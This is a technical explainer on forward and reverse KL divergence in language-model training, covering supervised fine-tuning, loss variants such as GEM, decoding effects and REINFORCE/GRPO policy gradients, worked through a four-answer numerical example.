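# KL divergence from the data in supervised fine-tuning, and what reinforcement learning and preference training minimise instead

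## The two directions of KL divergence and the example used throughout

Developers train a large language model in stages. Pretraining fits it to a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues on a smaller set of example responses written by people or another model. The next stage is usually reinforcement learning or preference training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a numerical score, the reward, determines which become more likely. Preference training uses pairs of responses and a judgment about which response in each pair is better.

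Every training stage changes the probabilities that the model gives to possible responses. Supervised fine-tuning moves them towards the example data, while a reward can move them somewhere quite different. Researchers usually describe these targets, and how far the model is from them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 as a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It has two directions, because the divergence of P from Q generally differs from the divergence of Q from P, and writers on language models often don't say which one they mean. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, criticises accounts that describe training as minimising a "distance" without giving its direction, even though the direction affects how the trained model treats unlikely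 text.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. So for each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution the policy and write it as π. It is too large to list. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens.

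Three distributions need separate names, although many accounts use one letter for all of them. The data distribution, p, is the one the training examples came from, and in practice nobody knows it. The empirical distribution puts equal weight on each example in the training set. The policy is the model's distribution. The first two can differ noticeably when the training set is small. For example, if an answer has probability 0.10 under p, a training set of ten examples will miss it about one time in three, and the empirical distribution will then give it probability zero.

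To compare training methods numerically, this report uses one small example throughout. It has one prompt with four possible answers, A, B, C and D, and the data distribution over them is p = (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). We treat each answer as a single item, however many tokens it has, and assume the training set is large enough that the empirical distribution equals p.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and perplexity

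An answer with probability p(y) has a surprisal of −log p(y), which is zero for a certain answer and grows as the answer becomes rarer. Entropy is the average surprisal of answers from a distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

In the example the four answers contribute 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, and the entropy is 1.280. With natural logarithms, as here, the unit is the nat; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The exponential of the entropy is the perplexity, exp(1.280) = 3.60, which one can read as the effective number of choices. Four equally likely answers would have an entropy of 1.386 nats and a perplexity of exactly 4, so p is a little more predictable than that. (For long texts people usually divide the total surprisal by the number of tokens before taking the exponential. Published perplexities are therefore mostly per token, while the 3.60 is per answer.)

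Cross-entropy takes its samples from one distribution and its surprisals from another:

H(p, π) = −Σ p(y) log π(y)

Suppose the answers come from p but the model gives 0.25 to each. Every answer then has a surprisal of 1.386 nats, and so does the average. That is 0.106 nats more than the entropy of p, and the excess is the KL divergence:

KL(p || π) = Σ p(y) log (p(y)/π(y)) = H(p, π) − H(p)

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For this pair, swapping the arguments changes the value from KL(p || π) = 0.106 to KL(π || p) = 0.122. The difference is small here, but it can be very large for other pairs.

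### Whose samples each direction averages over

Call the distribution at which training aims the target. Forward KL puts the target first:

KL(target || π) = Σ target(y) log (target(y)/π(y))

Reverse KL puts the model first:

KL(π || target) = Σ π(y) log (π(y)/target(y))

To estimate forward KL, we draw responses from the target and compare the probabilities that the target and the model give each one. For reverse KL, we draw the responses from the model instead. The forward average therefore leaves out any response the target never produces, however often the model produces it, and the reverse average leaves out any response the model never produces, however common it is in the target. Forward KL is infinite when the model gives zero probability to a response the target produces, and reverse KL is infinite when the target gives zero probability to a response the model produces.

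The two directions also require different information about the target. Samples from the target are enough to minimise forward KL, because it equals cross-entropy minus the target's entropy, which the model cannot affect. Maximum likelihood training on a dataset therefore minimises forward KL. Minimising reverse KL requires the target's probabilities, at least up to a constant factor, for responses the model itself produces. As Zucchet and Linderman (2026) point out in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, a set of example texts does not provide these probabilities.

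In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model that can compute probabilities for any text. At each position, the trainer can therefore compare the two models' full next-token distributions in either direction, whether the student or the teacher wrote the preceding text. Zucchet and Linderman accordingly treat the source of the samples and the direction of the divergence as separate choices. The choices depend on each other only when the divergence is over whole responses, because the forward divergence then requires samples from the teacher and the reverse requires samples from the student.

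### A target with two peaks

Suppose the target distribution over four answers, A to D, is (0.49, 0.01, 0.01, 0.49), so A and D are common and B and C are rare. Suppose also that the model can only be uniform, with 0.25 on each answer, or narrow, with probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01).

| Candidate | Entropy (nats) | Forward KL from the target | Reverse KL to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.386 | 0.595 | 1.273 |
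| Narrow | 0.168 | 1.572 | 0.623 |

Minimising forward KL selects the uniform candidate, which is far more spread out than the target, and minimising reverse KL selects the narrow one, which is far more concentrated. The target's entropy is 0.791 nats.

Almost half of the target's samples are D, but the narrow candidate gives D a probability of only 0.01, so this one answer adds 0.49 × log 49 = 1.907 nats to its forward KL. The other terms are too small to offset this. The low probability of D has little effect on the reverse KL, because the narrow candidate produces D only once in a hundred draws. Half of the uniform candidate's samples are B or C, which the target almost never produces, and those two answers add 1.609 nats to its reverse KL.

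A mode is a peak of a distribution. Forward KL is called mode-covering (or mass-covering) because, when the model cannot match the target exactly, the minimum tends to spread over all of the peaks. Reverse KL is called mode-seeking because its minimum tends to settle on some peaks and leave out others. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls the forward direction "inclusive" and the reverse "exclusive".

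The uniform candidate gives B and C a combined probability of 0.50, where the target gives them 0.02, yet they contribute slightly less than zero to its forward KL. The whole 0.595 comes from A and D having 0.25 each instead of 0.49. Forward KL therefore penalises probability outside the data only indirectly, because that probability is then missing from outputs the data does contain. Aboulalaâ connects this permissiveness with the long tail of implausible tokens in a trained language model. If the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, which is his illustrative figure, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one token from it. Deployed systems often cut off the tail when they sample, partly for this reason.

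### When the direction stops mattering

If the target itself is added to the list of candidates, it becomes the best one under both forward and reverse KL, because its divergence from itself is zero in both directions and every other candidate's is positive. The two directions therefore share a minimiser whenever the model can represent the target. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019) makes the general point that the two minima coincide over the set of all distributions and can differ only when a constraint narrows that set.

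The textbook picture of mode-seeking relies on such a constraint, since it fits a single bell curve to a target with two humps. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared that fit with one in which the model could set each outcome's probability freely. Reverse KL placed the bell curve on one hump, while forward KL stretched it across both. When the model could set the probabilities freely, both directions reproduced both humps. They conclude that the familiar intuition does not necessarily carry over to flexible models, including language models.

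Reaching the same minimum with either divergence requires a student with enough capacity and an optimiser that finds the global optimum. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that these conditions rarely hold when a small language model imitates a large one. Aboulalaâ argues more broadly that, in general, no setting of a model's parameters reproduces the true distribution of language. Even a model with enough capacity may pass through different distributions during training, depending on which divergence it minimises. Zucchet and Linderman show that the gradients of the two divergences agree, to first order, once the student is close to the teacher. Any difference in behaviour must therefore come from a student that cannot represent the teacher or that starts far from it.

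The mismatch in their toy model is adjustable. Each context (standing for the text so far) has a fixed random vector, and a single shared weight matrix converts that vector into a distribution over 64 tokens. With few contexts, the matrix could fit them all, and the student ended with almost the same entropy as the teacher under either direction of KL. With more contexts, the fit became imperfect, and the student ended with higher entropy than the teacher under forward KL and lower entropy under reverse KL. When there were too many contexts or the teacher was too diffuse, the student's entropy exceeded the teacher's under reverse KL as well. Reverse KL is therefore often, but not always, mode-seeking.

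Multiplying all of a model's token scores by a common factor makes its distributions sharper or flatter, and at an optimum neither change can lower the loss. From this, Zucchet and Linderman derive that a student at an optimum under forward KL has an average entropy exactly equal to the teacher's entropy plus the remaining forward KL. If such a student does not match the teacher, it is therefore too uncertain on average, by the amount of that remaining KL. The uniform candidate in the table satisfies the same equation, with 0.791 + 0.595 = 1.386.

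### The checker, the reference model and four questions

The four-answer example needs two more parts to represent training on a reward. The first is an automatic checker that gives B and C a reward of 1 and A and D a reward of 0. This is called a verifiable reward. In a programming exercise, for example, B and C could be two programs that work, and A a popular one with a bug. The most common answer in the data is then wrong. This can easily happen, because an answer with high probability under the data distribution is typical but not necessarily correct.

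The other part is the reference model, π0, which is the model before the training stage begins. In the example it equals p, as though an earlier stage had fitted the data perfectly, so it answers correctly half of the time (0.30 + 0.20). Real reference models do not match any dataset exactly, but with this simplification any later departure from p must come from the new objective, not from an earlier failure to fit.

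The example also assumes a policy that can take any distribution over the four answers. Forward and reverse KL to the same target therefore have the same best solution, and two methods that aim at different distributions will still end in different places with perfect training. Four questions are enough to characterise a method in this setting:

- Who supplies the samples: a fixed dataset, another model, or the policy itself?
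- What is the target distribution, if the objective has one?
- Which divergence to that target does the training minimise?
- How far from p is the best possible policy, measured by the forward KL, KL(p || π)?

A policy that never gives answer A is infinitely far from p in forward KL, because A makes up 40% of the data. This is true even if the checker would approve of everything the policy produces.

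### Three divergences that share a name

Papers on fine-tuning use "the KL" of a model to mean at least three things: the divergence between the policy and the data, between the policy and the target of the training objective, or between the policy and the reference model. A policy can be close to one of these and far from another.

Suppose that training on the checker's reward has so far brought the policy to (0.10, 0.50, 0.35, 0.05), and that the target is the filtered model (0, 0.60, 0.40, 0), which keeps only the correct answers, B and C, in their old proportion of three to two. The forward KL from the data, KL(p || π), is then 0.359 nats. The forward KL from the target is 0.163, but the reverse KL to the target is infinite as long as the policy gives A or D any probability. KL(π || π0), which reinforcement learning usually uses to measure distance from the reference model, is 0.278.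 If the policy reaches the target, the divergence to the target falls to zero, the divergence to the reference model rises to 0.693, and the divergence from the data grows without limit. Saying that "the KL went down" is therefore of little use without naming both distributions and their order.

The order of the arguments also matters when a model π is compared with its reference model π0. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) distinguishes KL(π || π0) from KL(π0 || π), which it calls anchored KL. KL(π || π0) measures how far the model has moved towards output that was unlikely under the reference model, so it suits someone worried about bizarre new output. Anchored KL measures the loss of behaviour that the reference model used to show, which matters if a model may have forgotten its general skills after training on a narrow subject. The four-answer example is idealised in that π0 and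 the data distribution p are the same, so anchored KL equals the forward KL from the data. When π0 and p differ, the two are separate quantities.

The most consequential mistake is probably confusing the reference model with the target. Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, a term that lowers the objective as the policy π moves away from the reference model π0. With the usual penalty, KL(π || π0), training minimises the reverse KL to a target in which the reward has reweighted π0's probabilities, rather than to π0 itself. Reversing the penalty to KL(π0 || π) does not make the whole procedure mode-covering. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the objective with this reversed penalty is not, in general, the gradient of a forward KL from any fixed target.

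## Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. People write some of them and stronger models supply others. A model's own outputs, with the wrong ones filtered out, can also serve as demonstrations, but they come from a different distribution and so set a different target. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) treat each prompt x as a random draw from a distribution of prompts, and each response y as a random draw from an expert's distribution over responses to that prompt. The expert's distribution is the data distribution, which we now write as p(y|x).

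With unlimited demonstrations and a model that can represent any distribution, the best this training can do is reproduce p, including its mistakes. In the four-answer example, the perfectly trained model gives the wrong answer A 40% of the time.

### Why maximum likelihood minimises forward KL

The likelihood of a training set is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its N responses. Maximising a product is the same as maximising its logarithm, which is a sum. Dividing by N and changing the sign gives the loss that training minimises:

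L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(y_i | x_i)

This is the average surprisal of the training responses under the model, so it is the cross-entropy H(p̂, π), where p̂ is the empirical distribution. As N grows, the average approaches the cross-entropy with the data distribution, H(p, π). For a single prompt, this is the entropy of the data plus the forward KL:

H(p, π) = H(p) + KL(p || π)

H(p) does not depend on the model, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises the forward KL. With many prompts, the same equation holds on average over the prompt distribution.

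In the example, training cannot lower the loss below the entropy of p, which is 1.280 nats, so a loss that levels off well above zero does not mean training has failed.

The names "forward" and "reverse" are not standard. Zeng and colleagues use "forward" for KL(π || π0), the divergence between a policy and a default policy, which is a reverse KL in this report's terms.

### From whole responses to tokens

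Because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the loss is a sum of next-token surprisals. The divergence splits in the same way, as Aboulalaâ writes out:

KL(p || π) = Σ_t E[ KL( p(· | x, y_<t) || π(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t stands for the tokens before position t, and the average E is over beginnings of responses from the data.

Suppose each of the four answers has two tokens, and that A and B share their first token, as do C and D. The two possible first tokens then have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 in the data. A uniform model has a divergence of 0.082 nats at the first token and 0.024 at the second, weighted by how often each first token occurs in the data. The sum is 0.106, which equals the divergence calculated over whole answers.

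Training averages the divergence over partial texts from the data, so the model only learns to continue text that a demonstrator wrote, whereas in use it continues its own. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, identify supervised fine-tuning with behaviour cloning, a method from robotics in which a learner copies an expert's recorded actions, and review a known result about it. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε per step in situations from the expert's recordings. Over T steps, the upper bound on its expected number of mistakes grows with T²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations where it makes more. If the expert also labels the correct actions in situations the learner reaches itself, the bound grows only with Tε. For T = 500 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 250 and Tε is 0.5.

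These are worst cases, and one odd word often doesn't ruin a text. But small errors per token add up. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over a 500-token response.

### The gradient

The network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities π by exponentiating them and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them. If the next token in the data is i, one step of gradient descent on −log π(i) raises the logit of i by 1 − π(i) and lowers the logit of every other token j by π(j), with both changes scaled by the learning rate.

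*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the rule with the same four probabilities as the running example. If the model's probabilities are (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10) and the training example is C, the step in the logits is (−0.4, −0.3, +0.8, −0.1). The paper describes this as a flow of logit to C from every other token, in proportion to that token's probability.

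The average step over the data is p − π, because gradient descent moves opposite to the loss gradient, π − p. For a uniform model, the step is (0.15, 0.05, −0.05, −0.15), which raises A and B and lowers C and D. The step is zero when π = p.

However, only the average step is zero when the model equals p. The step for C above, which starts from such a model, is far from zero. The steps for A, B and D are also nonzero, but they cancel the step for C when each occurs at its rate in the data. A model trained on small batches therefore keeps moving around p until the learning rate becomes small.

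### Masking and length

The derivation showing that supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL to the data assumes a particular loss and unlimited data. In practice, the loss differs and the data is finite.

One harmless departure is that training code usually masks the prompt, so only response tokens contribute to the loss. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) explains that the model still conditions on the prompt but is optimised only on the response. This is what fitting p(y|x) requires. Without the mask, the loss would also include the divergence from the distribution of prompts, and the model would use part of its capacity to imitate users.

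The derivation adds up the surprisals of all the tokens in a response and then averages over responses. If the code divides each response's loss by its number of tokens before averaging, tokens in short responses get more weight, and the minimum moves from p(y) to a distribution proportional to p(y) divided by the length of y. For example, if A has 100 tokens and the other three answers have 200 each, the model that minimises this loss gives A a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.40. That model is 0.059 nats from p, and more data would not bring it closer.

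Li and colleagues' published code averages the loss over all response tokens in a batch. In a large batch, this is nearly proportional to the summed loss. With one response per batch, it is the response's summed loss divided by its length.

### What a finite dataset changes

The loss is computed from the training set, not from the distribution that produced it. Suppose ten demonstrations for the example prompt contain A five times, B three times, and C and D once each. The empirical distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), and a flexible model reaches its lowest loss there. The forward KL from p to this distribution is 0.049 nats. The ten samples are about 1.5 times as likely under it as under p, the true distribution, so maximum likelihood selects it over p. If the model started at p, the first step of training would move it away, raising the probability of A and lowering that of C.

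Most fine-tuning datasets have only one response per prompt, so the empirical distribution for a prompt puts all its probability on that response, as does the exact minimiser of the loss. Training moves the model towards this minimiser without reaching it. The gradient shrinks but doesn't vanish, so the model keeps memorising for as long as training continues. If the one response is A and the model has reached (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), its training loss is only 0.030 nats, but it is 1.495 nats from p, much further than the uniform model was.

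Aboulalaâ argues that we need to train a model, even though the empirical distribution is already known, because that distribution gives every new text a probability of zero. The empirical distribution is the exact minimiser of the loss, and fine-tuned models can write new text because factors other than the loss keep training from reaching it.

The first is limited capacity. Imagine a thousand prompts that ask the same question in different words, each with one response. About 400 of the responses are A, 300 are B, and so on. A model that cannot tell the prompts apart has to use one distribution for all of them, and the best choice is close to p, whereas a model that can tell them apart may memorise each response. Real networks lie between these cases because they tend to represent similar texts in similar ways, so what they learn from one prompt carries over to others. One response per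 prompt can therefore teach a model a whole distribution, provided the model cannot fit each prompt separately.

The starting model affects how likely the fine-tuned model is to produce answers that are missing from the training set. If none of the ten demonstrations had contained D, the fine-tuned model could still produce it only because pretraining had given it some probability.

Early stopping determines how far the model moves from that starting point. If we start from the uniform model and apply the gradient rule to the ten samples with a learning rate of 1, the model reaches (0.43, 0.27, 0.15, 0.15) after four steps, and its divergence from p is 0.021 nats. Further steps keep lowering the training loss, but the divergence from p rises again, towards 0.049 nats.

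### Worse loss, better answers

Developers normally look for this turning point with a validation loss, the cross-entropy on demonstrations held out of training. An early result from OpenAI showed that the turning point need not be the best place to stop. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their supervised dataset had about 13,000 training prompts with demonstrations from hired labelers, and they trained for 16 epochs, or passes through the data.

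The validation loss showed overfitting after one epoch, but training for more epochs improved both human preference ratings and the score from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. The team chose its final supervised model by that score.

The four-answer example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose the model has memorised B, one of the two correct answers, with probability 0.97, and gives the rest 0.01 each. Its cross-entropy on new responses from p is 3.23 nats, far worse than the 1.28 of a perfect fit, because it gives the common answer A almost no probability. But 98% of its answers are now correct, up from 50%. A rater who reads one response at a time can't mark the model down for the answers it leaves out, but those omissions greatly increase the validation loss.

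This is only one possible explanation for the pattern. GPT-3 may also have needed several epochs to learn the form of a good answer. Either way, the team did not pick the supervised model closest to the data in forward KL, and a reward influenced the result before reinforcement learning began.

### Does fine-tuning narrow the output?

Memorisation should make the text of fine-tuned models less varied, and researchers have often reported that it does. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested this on six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions with demonstrations. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 the overlap in words and phrases between responses to the same prompt, so a higher score means less variety. Another language model graded the quality of the responses out of 5.

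On prompts for short constrained texts, the Self-BLEU of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 12.7 to 44.5, and its quality score rose from 3.8 to 4.2. Variety fell in all twelve comparisons except Qwen-3-8B on short stories. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this exception to the model's earlier post-training, because it kept trying to reason step by step even without an instruction template.

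How much diversity falls depends on how the pretrained model is prompted. Li and colleagues gave theirs five worked examples so that it would answer in the right form. Fine-tuning lowered the Self-BLEU diversity of Llama-3.1-8B only from 73.6 to 71.1 (higher is more diverse). The five examples had already narrowed the pretrained model's output a little, and some of the variety in its output without them probably comes from failing to do the task.

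The training data also matter. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked diversity through the stages of several training pipelines. One supervised stage, on step-by-step reasoning, kept 36% of the pretrained model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 54% on harder geometry problems. Another supervised stage preserved substantial diversity in summarisation and code reasoning. The paper suggests that the effect depends on how broad the fine-tuning data are. The trained models mostly lost diversity in meaning, as they still varied their vocabulary but used it to express the same content.

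Mathematics also gives the clearest case of the one-response problem, because a question may have many valid solutions but the dataset includes only one. On the MATH benchmark, *TMS* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt and sharply reduced the entropy of the final answers over repeated attempts. Some of that reduction is desirable, since a model that is right more often also gives fewer different answers. But reinforcement learning on the same task kept much more of the entropy and performed strongly over a hundred attempts.

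All of these comparisons use the pretrained model as the baseline, so they do not show whether the fine-tuned model is narrower than its data. If the demonstrations are all polite answers in one format, p is itself narrow, and a model that minimises forward KL to p should lose variety. Of the two causes Klypa and Cherednichenko give for the decline, only the neglect of rare patterns in the fine-tuning data is a failure to fit p; the other is that the model forgets some of what it learned in pretraining.

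Skobelev and Fithian (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare the diversity of fine-tuned models' responses with that of the data. They measure diversity by the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses are the same. Some models were less diverse than the data and others more, depending on the model and the dataset. Diversity moved towards the data's level as the number of demonstrations grew. They also prove that there is a limit to how far a model's diversity can be from the data's if its cross-entropy on the data distribution is close enough to the lowest possible.

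The ten-sample example shows both errors. The collision probability of p is 0.30. The model's is 0.27 two steps after the uniform start, so the model is too diverse, and 0.36 at the end of training, so the model is too narrow. The loss does not reward narrowness in itself. Whether a real model ends up too narrow depends on where it starts, how much data it has and how long it trains. With little data and many epochs, it is more likely to end up too narrow than too diverse.

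### GEM and other changes to the loss

Some researchers have changed the loss instead of collecting more data. Li and colleagues object that cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of every token other than the one in the data, including sensible alternatives, until it reaches zero. For example, training on "I like coffee" makes "tea" less likely after "I like".

Their method, GEM (Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization), keeps the flow of logits described above but changes its weights. Each alternative j loses q(j) instead of π(j), where q is proportional to π raised to the power 1/β, with β between 0 and 1. This makes q a sharper version of the model's own distribution, so common alternatives lose more than under cross-entropy and rare ones lose less. With β = 0.7, the step for C in the example changes from (−0.40, −0.30, +0.80, −0.10) to (−0.46, −0.31, +0.83, −0.06). Setting β = 1 gives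 cross-entropy.

The average step is now p − q, which is zero when q equals p. The model's distribution is then proportional to p raised to the power β. In the example, that is (0.36, 0.29, 0.22, 0.13), with an entropy of 1.329 nats and a forward KL from p of 0.009. So even with perfect training on unlimited data, GEM by design produces a flatter version of the data distribution.

Li and colleagues prove that the point that minimises GEM's loss also minimises the reverse KL to p, minus an entropy bonus. GEM never computes that reverse KL, which would require the probabilities under p.

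With one response per prompt, GEM still ends in memorisation, because q equals p only when the model is certain, but it memorises more slowly than cross-entropy. If the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.9 and a single alternative 0.1, cross-entropy raises the demonstrated token's logit by 0.10 and GEM raises it by 0.04.

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on about 61,000 examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. The average entropy of the next-token distribution on held-out examples was 0.42 with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. Single responses were equally good, but repeated sampling gained from the variety:

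| Test | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, one response: win rate against GPT-4 (%) | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Chat, best of 32 responses: win rate against GPT-4 (%) | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| Code, one response: problems solved (%) | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| Code, 100 attempts: problems solved (%) | 75.5 | 82.5 |

GEM also forgot less, with an average drop of 0.3 points on six general benchmarks against 1.5.

It is unclear how much of this goes beyond a change of temperature, the setting that makes a model's sampling sharper or flatter. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy computed on the model's distribution at temperature β. In theory, an ordinary fine-tuned model sampled at a suitably higher temperature should therefore give the same output as a GEM model. They argue that this doesn't hold in practice because fine-tuning stops long before the optimum, so the two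 losses produce different models. Li and colleagues also object that high temperatures make nonsensical tokens more likely. But in their chat and code tests, they sampled both models at temperature 0.6, which makes a cross-entropy model much sharper than the data and leaves a GEM model fairly close to the data. A comparison with each model at its own best temperature would be more convincing.

The independent results are mixed. In Klypa and Cherednichenko's tests, GEM lowered the Mistral model's Self-BLEU on the constrained texts from 44.5 to 27.7, with almost the same quality. On GSM8K, it raised the average success rate of three mathematical models but reduced the share of problems that each solved at least once in repeated attempts, for example from 81.7% to 76.2% for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B. Li and colleagues had found an improvement on the same benchmark, from 88.8% to 91.1%, with a general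 chat model.

Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU (Tempered Focal), combines GEM with extra weight on tokens to which the model assigns too little probability. It lowered the Mistral score further, to 21.2. It also raised Qwen-2.5-Math-7B's GSM8K coverage to 88.0%, but lowered that model's average success rate from 60.1% to 46.8%. They acknowledge that TOFU, unlike cross-entropy, does not minimise a well-defined statistic such as KL divergence.

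A simpler method adds an entropy bonus to cross-entropy. When Li and colleagues tried it, the model produced sentences with stray fragments of code and foreign words, because the bonus acts most strongly on tokens that are very unlikely under both the data and the model. *SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) applies the bonus selectively, using a mask that depends on how much room for exploration a token has. When reinforcement learning started from the resulting models, average scores over eight mathematical benchmarks were 2.06 points higher for a small Llama model and 1.20 points higher for a Qwen model. As a starting point for reinforcement learning, a model that is more diverse than p may be more useful than one that fits p exactly.

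### Decoding changes the distribution again

A trained model assigns probabilities to tokens, and a separate procedure, called decoding, uses them to generate text. Plain sampling draws each token with the probability the model gives it. Aboulalaâ notes that this is the only common decoding procedure whose outputs follow the fitted distribution.

Most deployed systems use something else. Temperature sampling raises the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, so that a temperature T below 1 favours likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it needs to reach a total probability such as 0.9. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Here is what they do to a model that has learned p perfectly, with each answer as a single token:

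| Decoding | A | B | C | D | Correct (B or C) | Forward KL from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.015 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.076 |
| Top-p, 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.56 | infinite |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

Greedy decoding always gives the most common answer in the data, which is wrong here. It would always be right if that answer were correct, as people more often hope. In both cases the output never varies, so nobody could tell from it that the model had learned the distribution perfectly.

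With longer responses, the effect also depends on how the responses divide into tokens. Suppose B, C and D begin with the same token and A with a different one. At the first step, greedy decoding picks the shared token, which has probability 0.60, over A's first token, which has probability 0.40. It then continues to B and never produces A, even though A is the most probable answer. Applying temperature 0.5 token by token lowers A's probability from 0.40 to 0.31, while applying it to whole answers would raise A's probability to 0.53.

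Even when greedy decoding finds the most probable text, that text may be nothing like the data. Aboulalaâ illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but it turns up only about once in 38,000 tries, and a typical sequence has around ten tails. Greedy text is like the all-heads sequence, which helps explain why it tends to be flat and fall into repetitive loops.

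## Policy-gradient training on reward alone

Supervised fine-tuning at its best reproduces p, mistakes included. Reinforcement learning instead raises the average of the reward r(y) that the checker gives to the model's own answers:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

When rewards are 1 or 0, J is the probability of a correct answer, which is 0.5 for a model that equals p. This objective has no KL penalty, so the effect of the reward is easier to see. Several recent training recipes also leave the penalty out.

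### The REINFORCE gradient

A checker can run a program or compare a number with the known solution, but it has no gradient. Policy-gradient methods don't need one. They use the identity ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns the gradient of J into an average over the model's own answers:

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

We can estimate the gradient of the expected reward by sampling answers from the model, multiplying the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its reward, and taking the average. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

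A sampled answer with reward 1 therefore produces the same update as a demonstration of that answer. If a model with probabilities p samples C, its logits move by (−0.4, −0.3, +0.8, −0.1), as in the supervised case. If it samples A, the reward is 0 and the logits don't change. In a response of many tokens, log π(y) is a sum over the tokens, so the same reward multiplies each token's gradient. A mistaken step in a solution that still reaches the right answer therefore becomes more likely too.

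### Baselines, advantages and GRPO

The average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own samples is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. We can therefore subtract any fixed number b, called the baseline, from the reward without changing the average gradient. The difference r(y) − b is called the advantage of the answer y.

A good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. With b = 0.5 in the example, a correct sample has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one has −0.5, so the model learns from its wrong answers too. The variance of a one-sample estimate, summed over the four logits, falls from 0.315 to 0.100.

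Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward and uses the prediction as a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, needs no second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each with the others:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

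If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. All-wrong groups are common on hard problems. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will get all eight wrong 92% of the time.

For a single prompt and a large group, dividing by the standard deviation changes the length of the average step but not its direction. Across prompts, it gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

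### The reward gradient beside the supervised one

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the samples | the data, p | the model, π |
| Weight on each sample | 1 | reward minus baseline |
| Average step in the logit of y | p(y) − π(y) | π(y) (r(y) − J) |
| Average step when π = p | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.20, +0.15, +0.10, −0.05) |

The data distribution p does not appear in the policy gradient. It still matters in the example because training starts from a reference model equal to p, but nothing then pulls the model back towards p. One step of size 1 takes the model to about (0.330, 0.351, 0.223, 0.096). Its accuracy rises from 0.500 to 0.574, and its forward KL from the data rises from zero to 0.012 nats.

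B and C have the same reward, but the logit of B rises by 0.15 and that of C by only 0.10. The difference is due to the factor π(y), which comes from sampling. The model produces B more often than C, so training reinforces B more often.

### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

One can also write the supervised gradient as an average over the model's samples. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, do this for a prompt with one demonstrated response y*. They give a sampled response a reward of 1 if it matches y* exactly and 0 otherwise, then multiply the reward by the weight 1/π(y). If the model produces y* once in ten samples, the weight of 10 cancels that frequency, and the average equals the full supervised gradient.

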